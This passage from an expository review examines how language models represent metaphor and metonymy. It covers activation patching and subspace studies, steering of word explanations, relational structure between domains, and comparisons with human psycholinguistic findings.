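Measurements like these show that a vector contains information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does by changing the vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records a vector inside the model during this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and puts the recorded vector in the same place. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the vector probably carried the location.

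In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) applied patching to seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model four labelled examples and then a short sentence to classify as literal or metaphoric. "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" differ in one word and need opposite answers. Patching changed the answer most at three places: the word that differed, the last token before the answer, and the end of the sentence, especially the full stop. The full stop has no meaning of its own, so the models seem to collect information about the sentence there.

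A full vector holds much else besides, so Li and colleagues searched for a smaller part that would do the same job. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for k directions within a vector of d numbers, with k equal to 16 or 32 and d in the thousands. The directions form the columns of a matrix R, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If h is the vector for the sentence being processed and h′ is the one to borrow from, the patched vector is

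h_patched = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀh′

The second term removes the component of h along the chosen directions, the third adds the component of h′ along them, and the rest of h stays the same. For example, in two dimensions with one chosen direction, if R = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 0) and h′ = (0, 10), the component of h along R is 5 × 0.6 = 3 and that of h′ is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The difference is 5, so the patch adds 5 times R to h, which gives (5 + 3, 0 + 4) = (8, 4).

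Training adjusts R for 1,000 steps, with the model's weights frozen, to make the patched model give the opposite answer. The success rate, the share of held-out sentences whose answer flips as intended, ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

A search that rewards flipped answers can mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch may work through a direction the model does not normally use. Suppose two sentences have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first number differs between them but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is 0 for both. Patching the first vector into the second along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0, 1), so the second number is now 1. If this changes the answer, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model stores the distinction along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues consider this problem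 less likely in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, which is where Li and colleagues patched.

### One subspace or eight

The adjectives in the main dataset come from eight domains: clarity, depth, light, strength, substance, taste, temperature and texture. Li and colleagues found that a subspace trained on all eight together worked better for depth than one trained on depth alone. If models held separate mappings for each domain, the subspace trained on depth alone should have worked at least as well. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

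| Domain | Trained on that domain | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Depth | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Light | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Strength | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Substance | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Taste | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Temperature | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Texture | 0.34 | 0.71 |

The pooled subspace won in all eight domains in all seven models. Li and colleagues conclude that it captures a general concept of metaphor.

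The comparison is weak evidence about whether the model represents depth metaphors differently from other metaphors. If both searches used the same layer and the same number of directions, the search on depth sentences could have found the pooled subspace, which scores 0.91 on depth. The search reached only 0.34, which suggests that it had too few examples and overfitted them.

Li and colleagues recognised this problem and retrained the pooled subspace for Gemma 2 9B on less data, using 255 examples to match the smallest domain. The pooled subspace still did better in six of the eight domains, though the difference for substance was well within chance. It did worse on light (0.41 against 0.52) and temperature (0.45 against 0.58). Most of its overall advantage came from depth, where it scored 0.86 against 0.23, and its average lead over the other seven domains was only about 2 percentage points.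 The control may also have used 255 examples from each domain, as its description seems to suggest, which would still give the pooled search about 2,000 in all.

More importantly, the pooled subspace was trained and tested on the same eight domains, although the test sentences were new. Yu's experiment has the same limit. Training on seven domains and testing on the eighth would show whether the signal extends to a kind of metaphor absent from the training data.

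The study's closest equivalent to such a test is transfer between parts of speech. Li and colleagues took 130 metaphors from Fig-QA, shortened to the form "The book is a puzzle", and computed the average difference between the vectors for metaphorical and literal sentences. Adding this noun direction to literal sentences with adjectives pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards answering "metaphoric". On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that literal sentences get the same answers as metaphorical ones, the noun direction scored 0.67 on adjectives, while the direction learned from adjectives scored only 0.47 on them. Transfer from adjectives to nouns was weaker, at 0.25 in Llama and 0.15 in Mistral 7B.

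This is evidence that the two datasets share a direction, but that direction may not represent metaphor. Both datasets use the same question and the same two answers, so the direction could represent the answer the model is about to give. Replacing the answer words with arbitrary labels and swapping the labels' meanings halfway through the test would distinguish these possibilities.

Every sentence also followed a template such as "The welcome is warm". Li and colleagues dropped a set of verb metaphors because the models classified them too poorly to analyse. Several of Yu's standard metaphors, such as "waste time" and "reach a goal", depend on verbs, so the results don't cover them.

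### Steering the explanation of a word

If the subspace holds a general concept of metaphor, it should also affect what a model writes. Li and colleagues had the models complete prompts such as "The pavement was icy. The meaning of 'icy' is", while they replaced the vector's component in the subspace with its average for metaphorical or literal sentences. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether each explanation was literal or metaphorical. The table gives the share of cases that changed in the intended direction, next to the share of classification answers that flipped.

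| Model | Classification | Explanation made metaphorical | Explanation made literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Even these modest effects required multiplying the change by five. At the original strength, the subspace made only 2 per cent of Qwen 2.5 72B's literal explanations metaphorical. If a vector measures 3 along some direction and the metaphorical average is 8, an ordinary patch sets it to 8, but the stronger one sets it to 3 + 5 × 5 = 28, probably far outside the model's normal range. In most models, adding the average difference between the two kinds of sentence worked better than the subspace, making up to 52 per cent of explanations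 metaphorical. The judge's labels matched those of one of the researchers on 79 of 100 explanations, so some of the changes may be judging errors.

When the intervention succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" pavement as "extremely cold and unfriendly" and a clear broth as "transparent and easy to understand". The intervention was the same for every word and contained nothing about unfriendliness or understanding, so the model must have supplied those mappings from its knowledge of "icy" and "clear". A general push towards metaphor can therefore combine with separate knowledge of what each word maps to. But dictionaries already list both metaphorical senses, so these examples don't show that a model could supply a mapping for a word that has no metaphorical sense yet.

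### A different target for each adjective

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, argues that metaphor consists of particular mappings inside a model, with no single signal for figurative language. The evidence comes from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Tuomi gave it pairs of short texts that use an adjective literally and metaphorically, subtracted one internal vector from the other, and converted the difference into a ranking of words with the matrix that the model uses to produce its output. The top words were different for each adjective:

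| Adjective | Literal side | Metaphorical side |
|---|---|---|
| cold | higher, Celsius, Fahrenheit | tense, atmosphere, mood |
| sharp | blade, blades, stainless | tone, sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | blinding, intensity, harsh | proud, gifted, amazed |
| heavy | load, exert, Hercules | mood, tense, gloomy |

For "cold", Tuomi also extracted the direction from three pairs of texts and added it to the model's vector for a text from the fourth pair. This made a literal text about temperature bring up "tense" and "chilly", while reversing the direction made a text about a mood bring up "below" and "freezing". It worked whichever pair was held out. "Sharp" and "bright" needed twice the strength to return to their literal domains.

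The wording of the texts may explain much of this. The literal text for "cold" describes ice in a bucket and ends with "The temperature was", while the metaphorical one describes a reception at a party and ends with "The atmosphere was". Anyone completing the second would think of moods, whatever adjective came before. The difference between the vectors therefore includes the difference between temperature and atmosphere, which is explicit in the texts. A better comparison would end both texts with "The atmosphere was" and describe one reception as cold and the other as crowded.

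The table doesn't rule out a general signal either. The method detects only differences that line up with words in the model's vocabulary, and a signal for metaphor doesn't have to resemble any word. Tuomi accepts that something missing from the ranking may still be present in the vector. Li and colleagues searched for directions by their effect on the answer, so they could have found a signal that Tuomi's method can't detect. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and four adjectives in one small model are too few to establish whether a general signal exists.

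### Argument and war in matching arrangements

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for mappings between whole domains. They tested three metaphors from Lakoff and Johnson: ARGUMENT IS WAR, IDEAS ARE FOOD and IMPORTANCE IS SIZE. For war and argument, they listed eleven pairs of concepts, such as "attack" and "criticise", "defend" and "justify", and "weapon" and "evidence". They computed a vector for each concept from texts that used it only literally, excluding phrases like "attack her argument".

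Cowley and colleagues then compared the steps between concepts within each domain. If the steps from "attack" to "defend" and from "ally" to "weapon" are more alike than most pairs of steps in the war domain, the steps from "criticise" to "justify" and from "supporter" to "evidence" should also be more alike than most pairs in their domain. The researchers ranked all pairs of steps in each domain by similarity and correlated the two rankings. They compared this correlation with the results for random pairings of concepts across the two domains, in which "attack" might match "evidence". This baseline matters because two steps that start from the same concept look alike whatever the pairing.

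In Gemma 2 2B and two 32-billion-parameter models, all three metaphors showed more agreement than random pairings. The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD was fragile and lost significance at layer 10 of Gemma when the researchers removed the one pair whose vector did not influence the model's writing.

Matching steps in the two domains pointed in almost unrelated directions, with average cosines between 0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. The step from "attack" to "criticise" equals the step from "defend" to "justify" only if the step from "attack" to "defend" equals the step from "criticise" to "justify". Because such matching steps differ greatly, no single offset carries words from war to argument. The two domains have a similar internal layout, but ordinary training has not arranged them into the parallelograms that Yu's analogical objective rewards. The comparison with Yu is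 loose, because these offsets join different words, while Yu's join two senses of one word.

Two domains may also have similar layouts for reasons other than metaphor. Words for size and importance both run from little to much, but so do words for loudness and price, so IMPORTANCE IS SIZE might match no better than any other pair of scales. The war list pairs verbs for actions with verbs for actions and nouns for equipment with nouns for support, and random pairings break up this grammatical match along with the metaphor. Comparing war with a domain that English speakers don't describe in terms of war, such as gardening, would show how much of the agreement is specific to the metaphor.

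Cowley and colleagues compared five professions role by role, matching a doctor with a lawyer and a patient with a client, and only two of the ten pairs of professions exceeded the baseline. This counts somewhat against the idea that any well-matched lists would agree, although the researchers think the professions were too similar for the method to work. They also stress that their evidence is correlational. Testing whether a model uses the shared layout when it reads "she demolished his argument" would require altering the vectors for war and checking whether the interpretation of the argument changes.

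## Why metaphor is harder than metonymy

Yu's network matched the two halves of a split word more often when their semantic classes were close, and Yu concluded that metaphor is harder than metonymy for models. It is less clear whether larger and newer models share the difficulty, because most later experiments test only one of the two. The answer also depends on the cause, since some possible causes would make metaphor hard for any system that learns from text, while others would affect only a small network or one way of scoring.

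### A comparison on recent models

No published experiment appears to have tested one recent model on both new metonymic and new metaphorical senses with the same scoring. The closest study, *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026), used a writing task in which models rewrote literal sentences to contain a metonymy or a metaphor. In one example, the literal sentence described researchers who "formed" a statement. The metonymic version replaced the researchers with a laboratory, and the metaphorical version replaced "formed" with "sculpted". People then judged whether each new sentence contained the intended figure and kept the original meaning.

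Ghosh and Jiang compared a plain prompt containing solved examples with a staged procedure. For metonymy, the staged procedure asked a model for places, groups or parts connected with the person in the sentence, and BERT picked the one that fitted best. For metaphor, a model proposed exaggerated verbs, and a sentiment program picked one with the right tone. The table also includes two measurements of the finished sentences.

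| Measure | Metonymy | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid sentences, plain prompt (250 tried) | 38.8% | 70.8% |
| Valid sentences, staged procedure, Llama 3.1 8B (250 tried) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Valid sentences, staged procedure, GPT-5 (100 tried) | 72% | 90% |
| Rise in surprisal of the replaced word | 3.78 | 4.35 |
| Similarity of old and new word, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Similarity of old and new word, Llama 3.1 70B | 57.8 | 57.3 |
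| Similarity of old and new word, Qwen3-30B | 90.9 | 92.8 |

Metonymy was harder to write than metaphor. Ghosh and Jiang explain that a metonymic noun has to refer to the same person as the original noun, which leaves few candidates, whereas many verbs can serve as a metaphor. Typical failures were "a bat" for a cricketer and "his chord" for a guitarist.

The design also made metaphor easier. For metaphor, the model could take a verb from any domain, but for metonymy it had to replace a human subject, and the valid cases were mostly places or institutions standing for people. Some sentences have no natural replacement of that kind. This would explain why GPT-5 did no better on metonymy than an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which got 74 of the same 100 right.

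Whether the surprisal figures make metaphor or metonymy look harder depends on which words one counts. The metaphorical verb had higher surprisal than the metonymic noun. But a metonymic subject also raised the surprisal of the unchanged verb after it, from 7.03 to 9.02, while a metaphorical verb hardly affected the noun. For noun and verb together, metonymy raised surprisal by 5.77 and metaphor by 4.99. The replacements also differ in how common they are ("Buckingham Palace" for "the Queen"), and Ghosh and Jiang do not name the model that produced the surprisals.

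The similarity rows are closest to Yu's measurement because they compare contextual embeddings. Metonymy stays within one domain, so one would expect "laboratory" to be closer to "researchers" than "sculpted" is to "formed". But the difference was under one point in two of the three large models, and in the third the metaphor pairs were closer. This is only weak evidence against a gap, because the metonymies are nouns and the metaphors are verbs, and because each pair consists of two different words, whereas Yu's measurement compared two senses of one word.

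A better test could use *ChainNet* (Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), which links the senses of nouns in a current version of WordNet, marks each link as metaphor or metonymy, and leaves homonyms unlinked. The test would repeat Yu's token-splitting experiment with these labels and compare metaphors with metonymies whose classes are equally far apart. It would still leave out verb metaphors such as "waste time" and "reach a goal", because the labels cover only nouns.

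### Shared contexts

A model that learns from surrounding words should link two classes more easily if they occur in similar contexts. Animals and their meat both occur near words for farms, weights, prices and legs, while words for food and time share far fewer contexts. On this explanation, models do badly on metaphor only because the classes it links usually have less context in common. The correlation between class similarity and accuracy in Yu's experiment fits this explanation well.

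But Yu measured similarity in the WordNet hierarchy, and classes that are far apart there can still appear in similar contexts in text. People waste, save, share and run short of both food and time. Conventional metaphors produce shared contexts like these in ordinary writing, so a model trained on more text has more chances to learn that the two classes behave alike. If shared contexts are the main cause, the gap should shrink as the training text grows.

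Yu's procedure removed some of these traces. At α = 0, "waste" became two tokens, one for food and one for time, so the same verb never appeared with both in training. Splitting "chicken" similarly weakens the link between animals and meat, but many other contexts still connect those classes. The test may therefore have put metaphor at a greater disadvantage than metonymy.

The main evidence against this explanation is a weak opposite trend that Li and Armstrong found in BERT, across only five metonymic patterns. Measuring how much the contexts of each pair of classes overlap in Yu's training text could settle the matter. If metaphors still lagged behind metonymies with the same overlap, some other factor would be involved.

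### The effect of the scoring rule

Part of the gap may come from the rule of choosing the nearest vector, which favours close classes. In Yu and Xu's earlier experiment, changing only the scoring rule roughly doubled the same network's accuracy, but they did not report whether metaphors gained more than other senses.

The scoring rule is probably not the whole cause, because under the same rule analogical training gave much higher accuracy than associative training on some distant alternations. This argument assumes that the training did not bring distant classes closer together, which Yu does not report. Rescoring the original vectors with a correction for the average shift between classes would show how much of the gap remains, without any new training.

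### Attributes and relations

Another explanation concerns what the two senses have in common. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In this theory, an analogy matches the objects in two domains, drops most of their attributes and keeps the relations.

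Gentner's main example compares an atom to the solar system, with the nucleus corresponding to the sun and an electron to a planet.

| Known about the solar system | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | No, it is an attribute |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | Yes |
| REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) | Yes |
| MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet) | Yes |
| HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) | No, although it is a relation |

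The last two rows have the same form, so the distinction between attributes and relations can't separate them. Gentner adds the systematicity principle, by which people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. The difference in mass helps explain why the planet goes around the sun and not the reverse. The difference in temperature doesn't, so people don't carry it over.

An analogy can also add knowledge. Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), work through "Socrates was a midwife", a comparison that goes back to Plato. A midwife helps a mother produce a child, and Socrates helped a student produce an idea. Both can be written in the same form:

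HELP(midwife, PRODUCE(mother, child))

HELP(Socrates, PRODUCE(student, idea))

Lining these up pairs the midwife with Socrates, the mother with the student and the child with the idea. The listener also knows that a child develops inside its mother before birth. This fact has no counterpart in the second line, but because it is connected to the matched part, the listener carries it over and concludes that the ideas were already developing in the students. The metaphor works even though children and ideas have hardly any attributes in common.

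"Waste time" works in the same way. Time lacks the weight, colour and taste of food, but the metaphor carries over a relation between a person and a limited supply, which the person uses up for little benefit. "Chicken" needs no such matching, because the bird and the meat share many attributes and a listener only has to know that one comes from the other. A model that relies on shared features would therefore manage the metonymy and miss the metaphor, which is how Yu explains the result.

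The central question is whether ordinary training captures relations, and the evidence is mixed. Cowley and colleagues found that models arrange the concepts of war and argument similarly, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues found strong signs of the parallelograms that Yu's analogical training rewards. Yu's network improved on distant alternations after training on analogies, so relational patterns were probably learnable from the data, even if masked-word training had not encoded them in a form the test could detect.

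Gentner notes that some metaphors match attributes, such as "She's a giraffe" for a tall person. If relations are the difficulty, as the theory holds, models should find these metaphors easy, however far apart the classes are. The visual items in Fig-QA come close to this type. Before extra training, Yu's BERT and LLaMA models did slightly better on visual items than overall (89.5 against 86.1 per cent, and 90.9 against 89.1), but GPT2-XL did slightly worse. With about 170 visual items, differences of this size could be chance. The theory also suggests that analogical training should help most with relations, but it raised BERT's and GPT2-XL's scores most on the visual items.

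People don't always favour relations either. Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Analogy* describes research in which people facing a new problem tended to recall earlier cases with similar surface features and often overlooked ones with the same structure. Later researchers disputed this finding. If it is right, models and people would share a preference for surface similarity.

### Open interpretations

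A metaphor may also leave the listener more to work out, because the listener has to use the subject to decide which fact about the comparison matters. Ye and colleagues use the example "The computer is a turtle", which probably means that the computer is slow, although turtles also live a long time. In Bowdle and Gentner's examples, "A child is a snowflake" suggests that each child is unique, while "Youth is a snowflake" suggests that youth soon passes.

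A metonymy usually has fewer possible interpretations than a metaphor. Someone who drinks a bottle drinks what is in it. But "begin the novel" can mean to begin reading it or writing it, and a corpus program ranked those two interpretations almost equally for "begin the book", so the difference is one of degree.

Ye and colleagues measured how often models choose the wrong property when interpreting a metaphor. Fig-QA pairs a metaphor comparing a computer to a turtle with one comparing it to a race car, and its human-written interpretations are that the computer runs slow and that it runs fast. The researchers placed both interpretations and a model-written literal paraphrase in a vector space, then measured how far a model's own interpretation of the metaphor lay from the plane through those three points. The measure can detect a model that talks about lifespan instead of speed, but not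 one that confuses "slow" with "fast", because both are on the plane.

One model took a sentence saying that monks "had the honor of a lawyer", which was meant as an insult, to mean that they had the privilege of legal representation. This interpretation was 0.79 from the plane, while an interpretation of the matching sentence about a knight was 0.12 from it. Half of o3-mini's interpretations were within 0.10 of the plane and only one in twenty was beyond 0.73, so interpretations that change the subject as completely as the lawyer one are probably uncommon. A person who checked a small sample rated the interpretations near the plane much better than the distant ones. The study included no metonymies, so it can't show that models misread metaphor more often than metonymy.

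If metaphors are more open, they should be harder to interpret but easier to write, because a writer can choose any of the many comparisons that work. Ghosh and Jiang's results fit the prediction that metaphors are easier to write. Context can also reduce the number of readings. In "The newsroom butchered you in that interview", the verb needs people as its subject, which makes it clearer that "newsroom" means the journalists. Human raters found metonymies more explicit in sentences with a metaphorical verb than in those without one (3.65 against 3.47 out of 5), and GPT-OSS-20B recognised more of them as metonymic (57 per cent against 52). But the model's improvement could also come from a tendency to answer "yes" to anything figurative, since these sentences contain a second figure of speech.

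Conversely, adding a metonymy did not help models with metaphors. Models paraphrased the sentences in literal language, and an automatic check scored whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.9 on metaphors alone and 79.4 on metaphors with a metonymic subject. Qwen3-30B scored nearly the same on both.

None of this can explain the gap in Yu's experiment, because the network had already learned the token for the figurative sense and only had to find its partner, so no reading was left open. Open interpretations matter more when a model has to explain a metaphor in its own words.

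### Extensions that run one way

Metaphors mostly borrow words from concrete domains to talk about abstract ones. For example, "grasp" applied to ropes before it applied to ideas. Xu, Malt and Srinivasan (2017), in *Evolution of word meanings through metaphorical mapping*, studied English over the past thousand years and found that metaphorical extensions were highly systematic. Yu's test ignored the direction of extension, averaging natural and reversed cases.

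Direction could produce the gap only if metaphors were more strictly one-way than metonymies. Suppose a model scores 0.4 in the natural direction for both. If it scores 0.2 backwards on metonymies and 0 on metaphors, its averages across the two directions are 0.3 and 0.2, and metaphor looks harder only because of direction. If it scores 0 backwards on both, the averages are equal.

Metaphors aren't obviously stricter about direction than metonymies, since the metonymies from animal to meat and from container to contents also run mainly one way. In a 2022 article, Bodo Winter and Mahesh Srinivasan found only weak evidence that concreteness predicts the direction of meaning change. Word frequency was a better predictor, with common words more likely to take on new senses.

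The invented tokens also gave the network no information about which sense came first. The larger models in Bonial and colleagues' container test preferred the natural direction, so models can learn at least one such preference from text, but this preference would barely affect scores under Yu's rule.

People seem to need time to sense a metaphor's direction. Bowdle and Gentner describe a 2004 experiment in which people accepted reversed metaphors as meaningful when they had to answer within 1.2 seconds, but rejected them when they had longer. Their explanation is that people first match the two domains, which works equally well in either order, and only then carry inferences from one to the other. Comparing vectors by distance resembles only the first step.

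### Novel and familiar metaphors

Many metaphors are so familiar that people may not need to work them out. Bowdle and Gentner call the process by which metaphors become this familiar the career of metaphor. The word "roadblock" presumably once meant only a barrier across a road. People then compared other things to roadblocks, as in "fear is a roadblock to success", and each comparison drew out the same abstract idea, an obstacle to a goal. With repetition, that idea became a second sense of the word. After that, a reader could simply place fear in the category of obstacles.

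Not every metaphor becomes an established word meaning. Comparing the sun to a tangerine relies on a shape and a colour that are unrelated, so "tangerine" is unlikely to become a word for round orange things. Someone could call an encyclopedia a silver mine, but "gold mine" already means a source of something valuable, and an existing expression tends to block a new one.

To test the theory, Bowdle and Gentner had 32 students read statements on a screen and press a key once they understood each one. Novel statements included "A mind is a kitchen", and familiar ones included "An opportunity is a doorway". Half the statements appeared as metaphors and half as similes, which used "is like" instead of "is". These are the average times in milliseconds.

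| | Metaphor ("is") | Simile ("is like") |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 3,245 | 2,871 |
| Familiar | 2,063 | 2,257 |

Students understood familiar figurative statements as fast as literal ones. They understood novel statements faster as similes, which fits the idea that people have to compare two things when no category exists yet. They understood familiar statements faster as metaphors, which fits the idea that people place the subject in an existing category.

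However, the novel and familiar statements used different words, and the familiar ones may have been better comparisons. *Roosters, Robins, and Alarm Clocks* (2006) tested this objection by comparing the effects of familiarity and aptness, or how well a comparison fits. Aptness predicted whether people preferred the metaphor form. Even if aptness explains why familiar metaphors are easy, people could still learn a metaphorical sense as they learn any other.

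For language models, this predicts that difficulty depends on novelty for every kind of extension, and there is good evidence that it does. Models in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* usually gave a novel use of a word higher surprisal than a conventional metaphorical use of the same word. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that large models did at least as well on benchmark metaphors, many of them familiar, as on literal rewrites. Metonymy also gets harder with novelty. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored much lower on invented containers.

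Novelty can't explain Yu's gap, though, because the invented tokens made every link between two senses equally new. It does help explain why the gap is hard to find in later benchmarks, since a model that has read about wasted time thousands of times doesn't need to extend the meaning of "waste" to understand it.

### Do people show the same gap?

If people also find metaphor harder than metonymy, a gap in models would be less of a defect. *Not all ambiguous words are created equal* (Klepousniotou, Pike and colleagues, 2012) studied how people process ambiguous words by measuring the N400, a change in electrical brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word that is larger when the word is harder to fit to its context. Responses to homonyms depended on which meaning was more common, while responses to polysemous words, both metaphorical and metonymic, reflected a core meaning that the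 senses share. The results also supported a division between metaphorical and metonymic polysemy.

Yurchenko, Lopukhina and Dragoy (2020), in *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy*, asked people to judge whether two-word phrases made sense. Each phrase used a word literally, after an earlier phrase had used it in the same sense or a different one. An English equivalent would be reading "hungry chicken" after "roast chicken". The brain response was the same whether the earlier phrase was metonymic or literal. The effect of metaphor fell between those of metonymy and homonymy, which suggests that a word's metonymic senses are more closely connected in people's minds than its metaphorical ones. Yu's results show the same order.

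Other evidence is less clear. *Sustained meaning activation for polysemous but not homonymous words*, another study of brain responses, tested metaphorical words such as "mouth" separately from metonymic ones, but its main contrast is between both kinds of polysemous word and homonyms. Early experiments that timed people recognising single words found an advantage for metonymic words, while later ones found an advantage for metaphorical words. These studies also use established senses. For new senses, French speakers rated metaphors and metonymies about equally plausible, although they noticed the metaphors more often.

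Temerko and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zhu in which preschoolers generalised regular metonymies quickly, without much earlier exposure. The children relied at first on concepts that develop early, and later also on patterns in the language.

The age at which children understand a metaphor seems to depend on its type. In experiments Gentner published in 1988, children as young as four or five could interpret metaphors by shared attributes, but interpretations based on shared relations became more common with age. No study seems to have compared regular metonymy and regular metaphor in the same children. Still, the separate research on each suggests that relational metaphors come later for people as well, and that children learn some metonymies from far less language than Yu's network read.
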